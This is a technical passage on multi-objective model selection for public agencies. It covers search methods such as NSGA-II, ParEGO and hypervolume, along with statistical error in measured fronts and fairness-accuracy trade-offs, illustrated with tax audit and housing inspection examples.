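A search can vary the model type, its hyperparameters, the weights on the training cases, the target and the decision rule. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the number of trees in a random forest and the maximum depth of each tree. The target matters at least as much as the hyperparameters. In the tax study, raising the threshold for an error from $200 to $10,000 more than tripled the random forest classifier's revenue.

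Each added choice multiplies the number of models to train. If an agency considers three model types with 20 combinations of settings each, two targets and three ways of weighting the cases, it has 360 models to train. Black and colleagues chose their settings by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts and trains each model five times, each time testing on the part left out. Doing this for 360 models takes 1,800 rounds of training. Varying the decision rules takes much less computation, because an agency can apply many rules to the same scores without retraining.

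The developers can't calculate a configuration's revenue or no-change rate in advance, so they have to train the model to find out. In one test in Basu, Alipour and colleagues (2025), *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors*, training and testing a language model took more than 8,000 seconds, while choosing the next configuration took about 10. When trials take that long, choosing them carefully can save a lot of time. A random forest trained on tens of thousands of tax returns usually takes far less time, so many agencies can run hundreds of trials and have less need for a sophisticated search.

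### Deleting the dominated configurations

The simplest search tries configurations from a fixed grid or at random, records every objective for each, and discards any configuration that another dominates. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) recommend this as a baseline in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, and generally prefer random search to a grid. Random search helps when only one of two settings matters much, because nine random trials test nine values of that setting while a three-by-three grid tests only three.

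With two objectives, the deletion takes a single pass through the tax models, sorted from highest revenue to lowest. A model stays only if its no-change rate is lower than that of every model above it. This leaves the same five models as the earlier comparison by hand.

The important step is recording every objective for each configuration trained, because a search that saves only the most accurate configuration may discard an excellent compromise between objectives.

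### NSGA-II

Unlike random search, evolutionary algorithms use the results of earlier trials to build new configurations from the better earlier ones. NSGA-II, published in 2002, is still one of the most popular evolutionary algorithms for problems with several objectives.

It starts with a set of configurations, often random ones, and sorts them into layers. The first layer contains every configuration that no other dominates. The algorithm sets these aside, puts the non-dominated configurations among the rest in the next layer, and repeats until none are left. For the nine tax models, the first layer is the Pareto front of five. The other four each form their own layer, starting with the monotone model, followed by the models with equal audit rates, equal true positive rates and equalised odds.

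Configurations in better layers survive first. If a layer has more members than there are places left, NSGA-II keeps the best configuration on each objective and then prefers those with the most empty space around them. It measures this space by crowding distance, which is the gap between a configuration's two neighbours on each objective, divided by that objective's range and added up. LDA's neighbours on the front are the two gradient boosting models, so its crowding distance is

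(10.20 − 4.05)/7.17 + (20.0 − 4.2)/19.8 ≈ 1.66.

The boosted regression has a crowding distance of 1.11 and the boosted classifier 0.89. With room for only three models, NSGA-II would therefore keep the two random forests at the ends of the front and LDA, which no weighted sum would select. With room for four, it would drop the boosted classifier, because crowding distance favours variety regardless of how useful a model is. An official might well prefer the boosted classifier to the random forest classifier, since it raises $1 billion more while increasing the rate of fruitless audits by 0.7 percentage points.

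The developers then generate new configurations from the survivors. Crossover combines settings from two survivors, for example the tree depth from one random forest and the target from another. Mutation changes a setting at random, for example from a depth of 10 to 12. The developers train the new models, pool them with the old ones and sort again.

Evolutionary methods work well with categorical settings and with settings that exist only for some model types, such as tree depth, which LDA does not have. They also make it easy to train many models in parallel. Their main disadvantage, according to Karl and colleagues, is that they tend to need many trials.

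### Bayesian optimisation and ParEGO

Bayesian optimisation puts more computation into choosing each trial. It fits a fast statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results so far. The surrogate predicts the result of any untried configuration and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. An acquisition function uses both to estimate how useful a trial of that configuration would be. The method trains a model with the configuration that has the highest estimate, adds the result to the data and refits the surrogate.

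ParEGO extends this to several objectives by combining them differently in different rounds. It rescales each objective to run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), draws random weights that add up to 1, and looks for configurations that minimise

max_j [w_j f_j(x)] + ρ Σ_j w_j f_j(x),

where f_j is the rescaled objective, w_j its weight and ρ a small constant such as 0.05. The first term is the Chebyshev rule from the comparison of tax models, which looks at the worst weighted shortfall. The second mainly breaks ties, so that a dominated configuration cannot draw level with a better one.

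Random weights make the search explore different parts of the front. With equal weights, LDA has the lowest value among the tax models, so ParEGO would look for improvements on LDA in that round. The boosted regression has the lowest value when revenue has a weight of 0.8. After the last round, the developers filter all the trials as they would after a random search.

### Hypervolume

Another approach is to measure the quality of the whole front and choose the trial that should improve it most. The usual measure is hypervolume. With two objectives, each option dominates a rectangle that stretches from its position back to a fixed reference point. The hypervolume is the area these rectangles cover together, counting overlaps once. With three objectives, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume.

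For the tax models, we can use a reference point of $0 in revenue and a 25% no-change rate. LDA raises $6.07 billion and its no-change rate is 12.2 points below 25%, so its rectangle is 6.07 wide and 12.2 high. To avoid counting overlaps twice, we can start with the model that raises the most revenue and add only the extra height that each later model contributes.

| Model | Revenue ($ billion) | Points below 25% | Extra height | Area added | Area no other model covers |
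|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest regression | 10.22 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 17.4 | 0.03 |
| Gradient boosting regression | 10.20 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 33.7 | 13.6 |
| LDA | 6.07 | 12.2 | 7.2 | 43.7 | 14.5 |
| Gradient boosting classifier | 4.05 | 20.8 | 8.6 | 34.8 | 8.6 |
| Random forest classifier | 3.05 | 21.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The total area is 131.7, in billions of dollars times percentage points. The last column shows how much area would be lost if the agency dropped that model alone. Dropping LDA would lose the most, 14.5, because it fills a gap between the boosted models that is 2.02 billion dollars wide and 7.2 percentage points high. The random forest regression raises the most revenue of any model but adds almost no area beyond what the boosted regression already covers.

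Hypervolume is popular partly because it is always consistent with dominance. If one set of options matches or beats everything in another set, and the reverse is not true, the first set has the larger hypervolume. But when neither set is better in this sense, which one has the larger hypervolume can depend on the reference point. With a 25% reference point, the two unconstrained classifiers cover an area of 86 and the two regressions cover 51. With a 50% reference point, the classifiers cover 188 and the regressions cover 307, because the regressions' revenue now adds much more to their area.

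A single number also cannot show how much choice the front offers. One model with revenue of $10.2 billion and a no-change rate of 12.1% would have almost the same area as all five tax models together.

Hypervolume's most serious omission for a tax agency is who gets audited. The boosted classifier mostly audits people between the fourth and eighth tenths of the income range. A model that audited only the poorest taxpayers would have the same hypervolume if its revenue and no-change rate were the same. Hypervolume can reflect vertical equity only if the agency adds a measure of it as another objective.

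### Choosing trials by their expected gain

Expected hypervolume improvement (EHVI) uses this area as a guide to the next trial. It fits a separate surrogate to each objective and calculates

EHVI(x) = E[HV(P ∪ {f(x)}) − HV(P)],

where P is the current front and f(x) is the uncertain result of trying configuration x.

Suppose one untried configuration has a 50% chance of raising $8 billion with a no-change rate of 14%, and would otherwise be dominated. Success would add (8 − 6.07) × (11 − 5), or 11.6, to the area, so the expected gain is 5.8. Another configuration has a 90% chance of raising $4.5 billion with a 4.2% no-change rate, which would add 3.9, and would otherwise add nothing. Its expected gain is 3.5, so a search using EHVI would test the riskier configuration first.

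### Which search methods work best

Basu and colleagues compared methods from both families on eight deep-learning problems, with prediction error and training cost as the objectives. They let each method use the equivalent of 20 full training runs and repeated each comparison 25 times. Their own method, PriMO, performed best overall. It is a form of Bayesian optimisation that begins with short training runs and uses experts' guesses about which settings suit each objective.

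This result is less impressive because the standard multi-objective methods did not receive the experts' guesses. When the guesses were bad for both objectives, PriMO's final results did not differ significantly from those of ParEGO and two other methods. Good guesses about settings may therefore help an agency more than a better algorithm would, as long as the method can recover from bad ones.

PriMO combines the objectives with a plain weighted sum, with new random weights each round. A weighted sum is weaker in theory because it cannot aim at a compromise like LDA, but PriMO did better with it than with a hypervolume-based formula that has stronger guarantees. With only 20 trials, finding good configurations quickly may matter more than reaching every part of the front. The search can also find a compromise like LDA by chance, and the final filtering will keep it.

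In *Dynamic Hyperparameter Importance for Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization*, Theodorakopoulos, Wever and Lindauer (2026) improved ParEGO in a different way. After an initial period, their version estimates which settings matter most under the current weights and holds the others at the best values found so far. They report final fronts 62% better than standard ParEGO's on tuning tasks and 71% better on artificial test functions. They chose the main tuning tasks because different settings mattered for different trade-offs, which favours their method, but it also beat ParEGO on randomly selected tasks.

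In their experiments, EHVI did very well on the artificial functions but soon stopped improving on the tuning tasks, which is a reason not to rely on artificial tests. The extra calculations in the new version of ParEGO take about 9 to 58 seconds per trial. If the new version needed 400 trials where the original needed 500, and the calculations took 58 seconds each time, it would save time only when a trial otherwise took more than 232 seconds. An agency whose models train in a minute might do better to run more trials with the original version.

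The tuning tasks came from *YAHPO Gym* (2021), a collection of test problems. Its own comparison of search methods includes a random search that tries four configurations at each step. Agencies should use a similar baseline, because random trials on four computers may be easier to set up and explain than a complicated search on one.

### Searches run by language models

Language models can also choose which settings to try. In *Multi-Objective Hierarchical Optimization with Large Language Models*, Schwanke, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) asked one to propose new settings for 15 problems with up to four objectives. The model often got stuck when it could propose settings from anywhere in the search space. Their improved method divides the space into regions, favours regions that contribute to the hypervolume or remain poorly explored, and asks the model for settings only within the selected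 regions.

On three engineering problems, including designing a car to be light and safe in a crash, the improved method beat every evolutionary algorithm in the comparison but not Bayesian optimisation. The main experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model, so they provide little evidence about what current models can do.

*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system, Sara, in which a language model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, controls Bayesian optimisation instead of guessing the numbers itself. Sara can query the surrogate for predictions, accept or reject its suggestions, narrow the range of settings and change the acquisition function. On artificial problems with two objectives, Sara's advantage over a version limited to a basic command line grew with the number of settings.

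The design may be more useful to public agencies than this result. Sara's software stores every measured outcome without permanently labelling it an objective or a constraint. If officials begin with a cap on audit costs and later decide that reducing costs below the cap is also worthwhile, the agent can turn the cap into an objective and reuse the earlier trials. Agencies running an ordinary search can get the same benefit by keeping a full record of every trial.

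### Training one network on several losses

The methods so far treat training as a black box and vary its inputs. Gradient methods instead work during training, adjusting a neural network's weights to reduce several losses at once. The gradient of a loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases, so moving the weights against the gradient reduces the loss.

The gradients of two losses can conflict. Suppose a network has two weights, and the first loss has gradient (2, 0) and the second (−1, 1). Adding the losses gives a combined gradient of (1, 1). Moving against it initially reduces the first loss at a rate of 2 but leaves the second unchanged.

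The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which Peitz and Hotegni describe in their survey, looks for a direction that reduces every loss. It moves in the direction

d = −Σ_k w_k ∇L_k,

choosing non-negative weights w_k that add up to 1 and make d as short as possible. In the example the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the direction is (−0.2, −0.6), and both losses fall at a rate of 0.4. Training stops when the shortest d is zero, because no small step can then improve all the losses at once.

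This finds one candidate for the Pareto front, but the agency usually cannot control which one. Starting again from different random weights may produce others, though not necessarily spread evenly along the front.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin et al., 2022) found that simply adding the losses, with standard techniques to stabilise training, matched or outperformed more complex methods. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin et al., 2022) reached a similar conclusion about weighted sums with well-chosen weights. However, *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian et al., 2023) proved that weighted sums can miss parts of the front, especially balanced compromises, even for linear models. This does not show that gradient methods find those compromises in practice.

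Gradient methods would be of little use for the tax models. Random forests do not train by adjusting a shared set of weights. The no-change rate also depends on which returns score in the top 0.644%, and a tiny change in the scores usually does not alter that list, so the rate's gradient is zero almost everywhere. To use gradients, a developer would have to replace the no-change rate with a smoother proxy.

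### Fairness as an objective in the search

Automated model selection can include fairness like any other objective. Developers choose a fairness measure, calculate it for every trial and keep the configurations that no other dominates. The search can also vary the settings of methods meant to make a model fairer, such as the strictness of a constraint.

A search doesn't need a gradient, so it can measure fairness on the final audit list instead of on predictions for everybody. That could avoid the main problem with the constrained tax models.

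However, a fairness objective can keep a model on the front even if it finds few true cases. Selecting people at random gives every group the same expected selection rate, so if the objective is to minimise the gap in those rates, a random list may be on the front. NSGA-II would keep it as the best option on that objective. Karl and colleagues note that some applications need no further improvement once fairness reaches a required level. In those cases, a constraint makes more sense than an objective, and the search can devote its trials to models that officials might use.

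A single measure of fairness may also be insufficient. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs*, warn that balancing a model's treatment of men and women can change its performance for other groups. They give the example of glaucoma, an eye disease that is more common among Black people and, within that group, affects men more than women. A screening model could look fair by sex and by race separately and still miss too many cases among Black men.

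One proposal is to compare whole fronts by how close their options come to the best possible front, how widely and evenly the options spread, and how many there are. The results appear in a radar chart and a table. This gives more information than hypervolume alone, but it compares the systems that produced the fronts, so officials still need another way to choose a model.

### Too many objectives

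A configuration that is dominated on one set of objectives may no longer be dominated when another objective is added. Five of the nine tax models are on the Pareto front for revenue and the no-change rate. Adding cost as a third objective raises the number to six, and adding overlap with the oracle's audits as a fourth raises it to seven.

The effect is stronger in larger searches. If the objectives are unrelated, one random configuration has a one in four chance of beating another on both of two objectives, but a 1 in 256 chance of beating it on all of eight. The table shows how many of 100 random configurations are on the front on average.

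| Unrelated objectives | Configurations on the front, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 28 |
| 6 | 59 |
| 8 | 82 |

Real objectives are often related, which makes the front smaller. Basu and colleagues note that in existing benchmarks with more than three objectives, the objectives tend to be highly correlated. If two measures nearly always rise and fall together, an agency can usually drop one from the search and lose little.

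Crowded fronts also make searching harder. When almost every configuration is in NSGA-II's first layer, sorting into layers does little to rank them. Crowding distance becomes less meaningful too, because a configuration's nearest neighbours on one objective may be far away on another. Calculating the expected gain in hypervolume also takes much more computation as objectives are added. Karl and colleagues cite a method whose computation grows roughly as n^(m/2) for n options and m objectives, so with 100 options, going from four objectives to eight multiplies the work by about 10,000.

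Each added objective makes the front harder to cover and the results harder to read. Ten models might give a reasonable picture of a front with two objectives, which is a curve. With three objectives the front is a surface, and covering it equally finely takes about 100 models. Four objectives take about 1,000. Officials can read a curve at a glance, but with four objectives they would need several charts, and a model that looks poor in one may be on the front because of an objective shown in another.

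One solution is to ask officials for some of their preferences before or during the search, by having them set limits, describe an ideal result or choose between pairs of models. Karl and colleagues point out that this helps the search concentrate on relevant options and find them sooner. If the IRS ruled out no-change rates above 15%, for example, the search could stop running trials on models like the two regressions. But officials who set such a limit too early may not learn how much revenue it would lose, so it is safer to set it after a first, broad search.

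## Why a measured front can mislead

A search compares model configurations by their results on validation data, which are past cases kept out of training. Those results are only estimates, because they depend on which cases are in the validation data. The search also favours configurations that did well on those cases by chance, and the cases an agency meets later may be different.

### The error in a single point

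Suppose the hypothetical housing office has validation data on 500 buildings in its poor districts, 40 of which have a serious violation. A model finds 20 of the 40, so its measured recall is 0.5. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/40) ≈ 0.079,

or about 8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% to 65%. The 460 buildings without a violation do nothing to narrow it, because recall depends only on true cases. Halving the error would take 160 true cases, which at a violation rate of 8% means inspecting 2,000 buildings.

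The tax-audit front has a similar weakness. The held-out quarter of the research audits contains about 18,000 returns, so a list of 0.644% of them has about 116. The real number varies by model because the sample is stratified and returns carry different weights. On such a list, the no-change rates of the two unconstrained tree classifiers, 3.5% and 4.2%, differ by less than one return, and those of the two regressions differ by about four. LDA and the boosted classifier differ by about ten, so the broad shape of the front is more reliable than the order of neighbouring models. The random forest classifier's small advantage over the monotone model may be noise.

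### The luckiest of 100 configurations

Suppose the office tries 100 configurations that all have a true recall of 0.5 in poor districts, and that their errors are independent and normally distributed. The largest of the 100 errors will be about 2.5 standard errors above zero on average, so the best configuration would appear to have a recall of about 0.7, 20 points above its true value. With 10 configurations the bias would be about 12 points, and with 1,000 it would be about 26.

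A configuration can reach the measured front through luck. Barring ties, the one with the highest measured recall in poor districts is on the front however poorly it performs on other objectives, because no other configuration dominates it. NSGA-II is designed to preserve such extreme points.

In practice the bias is smaller, because the office tests every configuration on the same 40 buildings. Some violations are easy to predict and most models find them, while others are hard and most models miss them. If two configurations with a recall of 0.5 agree on 90% of true cases, the correlation *r* between their errors is 0.8. When every pair has the same correlation, the bias from picking the best of 100 is roughly

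2.5 × SE × √(1 − r),

or about 9 points when *r* is 0.8. It is smaller still if some configurations really are better than the rest, because luck then has less influence on which one wins.

Error shared by all the configurations shifts the whole front without changing which configuration does best. If the 40 buildings happen to be easy ones, the whole front will look too good. Comparisons between configurations are therefore more reliable than the level of the front. For two configurations that agree on 90% of true cases, the standard error of the difference in recall is 5 points, compared with 11 if their errors were independent.

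### Fronts that change on new data

Sampling error can also put the wrong models on the front. Suppose model A finds 210 serious violations in the validation data, 18 of them in poor districts, and model B finds 204, 22 of them in poor districts. Both are on the front. On a fresh set of cases, A finds 208 violations with 20 in poor districts, and B finds 203 with 19. A now dominates B, and an official who chose B to help poor districts would have found more violations there with A.

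In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to measure this problem. They re-evaluate the configurations from the validation front on separate test data and draw two new fronts. The optimistic front keeps the configurations that no other in the group dominates on the test data, which in the example is A. The pessimistic front keeps those that dominate no other in the group, which is B. It represents the worst choices an official could make by trusting the validation results. The "approximation gap" is the difference between the hypervolumes of the two fronts, and it is zero if no configuration in the group dominates another on the test data.

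An experiment on the German credit data used 60% of the cases for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The objectives were precision and recall, and a random search chose the settings of a random forest and a linear classifier.

| Model | Configurations tried | Validation hypervolume | Optimistic test hypervolume | Pessimistic test hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 |
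| Random forest | 100 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.597 |
| Random forest | 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 |
| Random forest | 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 |
| Linear | 50 | 0.580 | 0.599 | 0.597 |
| Linear | 100 | 0.594 | 0.580 | 0.563 |
| Linear | 200 | 0.633 | 0.599 | 0.586 |
| Linear | 500 | 0.634 | 0.592 | 0.564 |

Going from 50 to 500 configurations raised the random forest's validation hypervolume by 0.090 but its pessimistic test hypervolume by only 0.007. The linear model's validation results improved while both its test figures fell. The longer search had mostly found configurations that suited the validation cases.

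Feurer and colleagues count one type of model as better than another only if its pessimistic hypervolume exceeds the other's optimistic one. By that rule, the figures in the table show the linear model ahead after 50 configurations, the random forest ahead after 100 and 200, and neither ahead after 500. In their discussion, Feurer and colleagues name no winner after 100, although their figures meet the rule. They used one small dataset with about 200 test cases, so some of the gap comes from noise in the test results. An agency with tens of thousands of records would probably see a smaller gap.

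Feurer and colleagues warn that redrawing the front on the test data and discarding models that have become dominated overstates how good the search was, because an official relying on validation results might have picked one of the discarded models. This method also rewards searches that return as many models as possible, since the test data are then used to choose among them.

### When the cases are different

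Standard errors do not account for change over time, and collecting more records from the same years does not reduce its effect. Suppose the share of buildings with serious violations falls from 8% to 6% in a city of 1,000 buildings. A model that still finds half of them with 100 inspections will find 30 instead of 40, so its precision will drop from 40% to 30%.

Other changes affect some models more than others. If Chicago reassigned its inspectors, a ranking that used the inspector's group would lose much of its value, while one that ignored the group would not. Bias can change too, as it did in Amsterdam's pilot of a welfare model.

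Validation data can also be unrepresentative even when nothing has changed, because agencies often record outcomes only for the people or buildings they select. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) work out what an agency can still conclude from such data in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. In their main case, the decision is yes or no, accuracy is measured by the error rate in each of two groups, and unfairness is measured by the gap between the groups' selection rates.

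The method fills in every missing outcome with the existing model's own prediction, which is the assumption most favourable to that model. For the housing office, this means assuming that the model is right about every building nobody inspected. If the model is off the front even under this assumption, a single alternative rule has lower error rates in both groups and no wider gap in selection rates, whatever the missing outcomes are. If the model is on the front under this assumption, the agency cannot rule out that it is on the true front.

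The agency can estimate the front itself if two stronger assumptions hold. Among buildings with the same recorded features, those that inspectors visited must be as likely to have violations as those they didn't visit. Every kind of building must also have had a reasonable chance of a visit. The agency can then give more weight to the kinds that inspectors rarely visited, so that an inspected building that had a 10% chance of a visit counts ten times. The first assumption fails if inspectors act on tips that aren't recorded. Random inspections, like the IRS's research audits, satisfy both assumptions by design.

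### Too little data to train on

The errors described so far come from measuring finished models, but a small training sample also distorts the models themselves. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025; revised October 2026) studies how this affects two groups. Earlier theory, such as *Algorithm Design* (2026), described the front assuming the whole population is known.

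In their setting, an agency has to use one linear model for a red group and a blue group, although people's characteristics predict outcomes differently in each. R_r and R_b are the groups' mean squared errors, and unfairness is the gap between them. The agency chooses a weight λ and wants the model that minimises

λR_r + (1 − λ)R_b.

Varying λ traces the whole front if each group's own best model predicts that group at least as well as the other.

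Their main result is that limited data can change each group's error a lot while barely raising the overall error. Suppose one characteristic, *x*, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups, and the outcome rises with *x* at a slope of 1 in the red group and 3 in the blue group. If λ is one half, the best shared slope is 2, and each group's error, excluding unavoidable noise, is 1. If sampling error moves the slope to 2.1, the red group's error rises to (2.1 − 1)² = 1.21 and the blue group's falls to (2.1 − 3)² = 0.81. The average error rises by only 1%, although the red group's rises by 21%.

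This happens because the intended model sits at the minimum of the weighted error, where small changes in the slope barely matter. It does not sit at the minimum of either group's own error. An agency that tracked only the weighted total would therefore miss the shift. (The bound on losses from prediction errors proved by Rolf and colleagues also concerns a weighted total.)

Fallah and colleagues also limit how far the fitted models can be from the intended ones along the whole front. With high probability, the largest difference in the groups' errors shrinks roughly in proportion to

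1/√n_r + 1/√n_b,

where n_r and n_b are the numbers of training cases from each group. With 10,000 red cases and 100 blue ones, this sum is 0.11. Another 10,000 red cases would lower it only to 0.107, whereas another 300 blue cases would lower it to 0.06. The limit holds for every λ at once, so the agency can look at the fitted models before choosing its weight. But it includes a constant that depends on the population, so it is a better guide to where more data would help than to the error in a particular front.

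### Dividing data collection between groups

How an agency should divide its data collection depends on what it already knows. It may know how characteristics vary in each group, for example from administrative records, and lack only outcomes. In the simplest case, where characteristics are uncorrelated and equally variable within a group, the best division is then

n_r/n_b = λσ_rρ_r / ((1 − λ)σ_bρ_b),

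where σ measures the noise in a group's outcomes and ρ the spread of its characteristics. If λ is 0.8 and the groups are otherwise alike, an agency that can afford 1,000 records should collect 800 from the red group and 200 from the blue group. If the blue group's outcomes are twice as noisy, it should collect about 667 and 333.

If the agency has to use the same sample to learn how characteristics vary, there is a second source of error. The best shared model is an average of the two groups' own models, with weights that depend on this variation. Mistakes in those weights matter more when the groups' models are further apart, and reducing them requires equal-sized samples from the two groups. In simulations, the best red share moved from near λ towards one half as the groups became more different.

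Limited data can harm one group more than another even when both groups have the same number of training cases. In a simulation with 30 training cases from each group and 15 characteristics, limited data raised the error more in the group whose characteristics varied more.

These results are for linear models with squared error and equally costly records. The same uneven effects appear in an extension to logistic regression, but the theory does not cover selecting a fixed number of people from the top of a ranking.

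### Testing whether a better model exists

An agency may not need the whole front if it only wants to know whether something better than its current model exists. The answer can decide a US discrimination case, because a policy that disproportionately harms one group may be illegal if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) split the data at random into two halves. They use one half to train a challenger and the other to test whether it is more accurate for each of two groups and narrows the gap between them. The challenger passes only if all three improvements are statistically significant. The choice of challenger does not bias the test, because that choice never uses the second half. They repeat the process on several random splits and take the median p-value,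 which makes it harder to get a pass by re-splitting the data until a lucky result appears.

They applied this to the hospital software that ranked patients by predicted cost, using 48,784 records. They measured accuracy by the average number of chronic illnesses among the selected patients in each group, and unfairness by the difference between the two averages. A random forest trained to predict illness raised the average from 6.5 to 7.6 for Black patients and from 5.1 to 7.4 for White patients. The difference fell by roughly 82%, from 1.4 to about 0.25. Allowing for sampling error, the largest reduction they could establish without losing accuracy was 64%.

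When they instead measured accuracy by the cost of the selected patients' care, they could not show that a better model existed, which is unsurprising because the hospital's software was built to predict cost.

A positive result lets an agency conclude that a better model exists and that its search method can find one. A negative result does not rule out a better model, because the agency may have had too little data or used too weak a search.

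Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, avoid relying on a search by estimating the boundary of everything that any rule could achieve. This works because the achievable pairs of group errors form a convex set, so a researcher can describe it fully by how far it extends in each direction. They then provide three tools:

- A test of whether the current model is on the front. Rejection means that some alternative is at least as good on both groups' errors and the gap between them, and better on at least one.
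- A test of whether to ban group identity as an input. Rejection means that the ban would make every point on the front worse, although the law may require it anyway.
- An estimate, with its sampling error, of how far the current model is from the fairest point on the front.

A 2025 revision of *Inference for an algorithmic fairness-accuracy frontier* applies the method to hospital care management and finds alternatives that are both fairer and more accurate. Liu and colleagues extend the approach to missing outcomes and add confidence sets for the front, which would let an agency rule out error combinations that are implausible given its data.

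Auerbach and colleagues point out that Liu and Molinari's method does not account for limits on the whole list, such as a fixed number of places. Tax audits and housing inspections have such limits, so the split-sample test suits them better.

### Reporting a front

An agency should use one set of records to search for configurations and another to report their results. It should settle on a shortlist before looking at the second set, and it needs new data if it searches again afterwards. Splitting the records leaves few cases from small groups in each set. If the housing office has 120 true cases from poor districts and divides them equally between training, searching and reporting, it has 40 for each, and the standard error of recall is back to 8 points. Cross-validation lets training and searching share records, which leaves more for reporting.

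Each reported point should have an interval, and the intervals should be wider the more of them there are. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) proves that error bounds for separate objectives also hold jointly, with a minor loss of confidence. The same reasoning applies to a list of models. Five models with two objectives each need ten intervals, and making each a 99.5% interval gives at least 95% confidence that all ten hold. This widens the interval for recall in poor districts from 15 percentage points either side to about 22. Reporting all 100 configurations this way would widen it to 29, which is another reason to settle on a shortlist first.

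For choosing between two models, an interval around the difference in their results is more useful. The office can resample its reporting cases many times, recalculate both models' results on each resample and see how much the difference varies. It can also count how often each model stays on the front. A model that stays on the front in 95% of resamples is a safer choice than one that does so in 55%.

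The reporting data should also come from a later period. An agency could train on records from 2021 to 2023, run the search on 2024 data and report results on 2025 data. A random split cannot reveal change over time, because both halves come from the same years. If the ranking of the shortlisted models changes between 2024 and 2025 by more than sampling error would explain, the agency should expect further changes and repeat the comparison after deployment. The last period must be old enough for its outcomes to be known, and a complicated audit may take a long time to produce one.

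## How large the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is in practice

In a 2021 study, Rodolfa and colleagues tested their models on later periods. They expected that making the models fairer would reduce accuracy, but in four settings they found almost no loss. Research published in 2026 supports part of this result and describes conditions under which the loss is large.

### Four programmes tested on later years

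The settings were mental-health outreach in Johnson County, housing inspections in San Jose, support for schoolchildren in El Salvador, and DonorsChoose, a US website where teachers ask the public to pay for classroom supplies. The researchers worked with government agencies on the first three. They added DonorsChoose because its data are public, and for it they imagined a programme to help projects at risk of going unfunded.

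| Setting | Outcome predicted | Places | Groups compared | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County | Jail booking within a year | 500 | Race and ethnicity | 12% |
| San Jose | Housing violation within a year | 500 | Neighbourhood income | 43% |
| El Salvador | Pupil does not return next year | 10,000 | Over-age pupils and others | 25% |
| DonorsChoose | Project not fully funded in four months | 1,000 | School poverty | 24% |

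The researchers argue that the worst mistake in a programme that offers help is to miss someone who needs it, so they measured fairness by comparing recall between groups. If a programme reaches 30% of the true cases in one group and 20% in another, the disparity is 50%.

Giving each group its own score threshold removed the disparities. The method ranks people within each group and works down all the lists together, keeping recall (the share of true cases reached) about equal across groups, until every place is filled. Lowering a group's threshold never reduces its recall, so apart from ties there is only one solution for a given number of places.

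An agency doesn't know who the true cases are when it decides, so it has to set the thresholds from earlier data. The researchers trained models on one cohort and used the next cohort to choose a model and set the number of places for each group. They then retrained the model and tested it on a third, later cohort. Each setting had between 5 and 10 test cohorts.

Without adjustment, disparities ranged from 50% in Johnson County, in favour of white people, to 250% in El Salvador. The adjustment removed most of the disparity in every setting and changed average precision by at most one percentage point. In a first experiment on a single period in Johnson County, precision fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points across all the models.

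None of the differences in precision was statistically significant, but with so few test cohorts, this is only weak evidence that there was no difference. The size of the differences is more informative. One percentage point of precision is 5 people in Johnson County or 100 pupils in El Salvador. Precision was roughly 50% or higher in all four settings, so losing one point would mean finding at most about 2% fewer true cases.

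The method was less reliable for small groups. In Johnson County, recall had been 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, and the adjustment made the two nearly equal. Hispanic people made up about 11% of each cohort, and their results varied much more from one period to the next. Choosing a separate best model for each group made this worse, probably because a model can look good on a small group by chance.

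### Why equal recall can cost so little

Suppose a programme has 500 places and finds 250 true cases. Group A has 720 true cases and group B has 275. The people in group A who only just get a place score 0.50 on average, and the people in group B who only just miss out score 0.47 on average. The programme gives 40 of group A's places to group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
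| True cases found before | 200 (27.8%) | 50 (18.2%) | 250 |
| True cases found after | 180 (25.0%) | 68.8 (25.0%) | 248.8 |

If the scores are calibrated, this removes a disparity of 53% at a cost of 1.2 expected true cases, or 0.24 percentage points of precision. In general, replacing *m* of *k* people lowers precision by

(m/k) × (s_A − s_B),

where s_A and s_B are the average scores of the people who lose and gain places. The cost is small when both numbers in the product are small.

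Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that tight budgets help keep the trade-off small. When a programme can take only a few people, the cut-off is high and true cases are common on both sides of it, so a small shift in the thresholds moves many of them across. They did not test this hypothesis directly. In Johnson County, precision was almost the same with and without the fairness adjustment for every number of places they tried.

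In the first experiment, the scores also seem to have been imperfect or the measurements noisy. The standard deviation of the change in precision was 0.0087, far larger than the average change, so precision must have risen for some models. If scores are calibrated in both groups, moving places to people with lower scores cannot raise the expected number of true cases, so any rise must come from luck or from scores that understated the risk in the group that gained places.

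### When the cost is large

The same programme would lose many more true cases if scores in group B fell steeply below the cut-off. If the next people in line had an average score of 0.20, equalising recall would take about 67 replacements instead of 40, because each would add fewer true cases. The programme would lose about 20 true cases, or 4 percentage points of precision.

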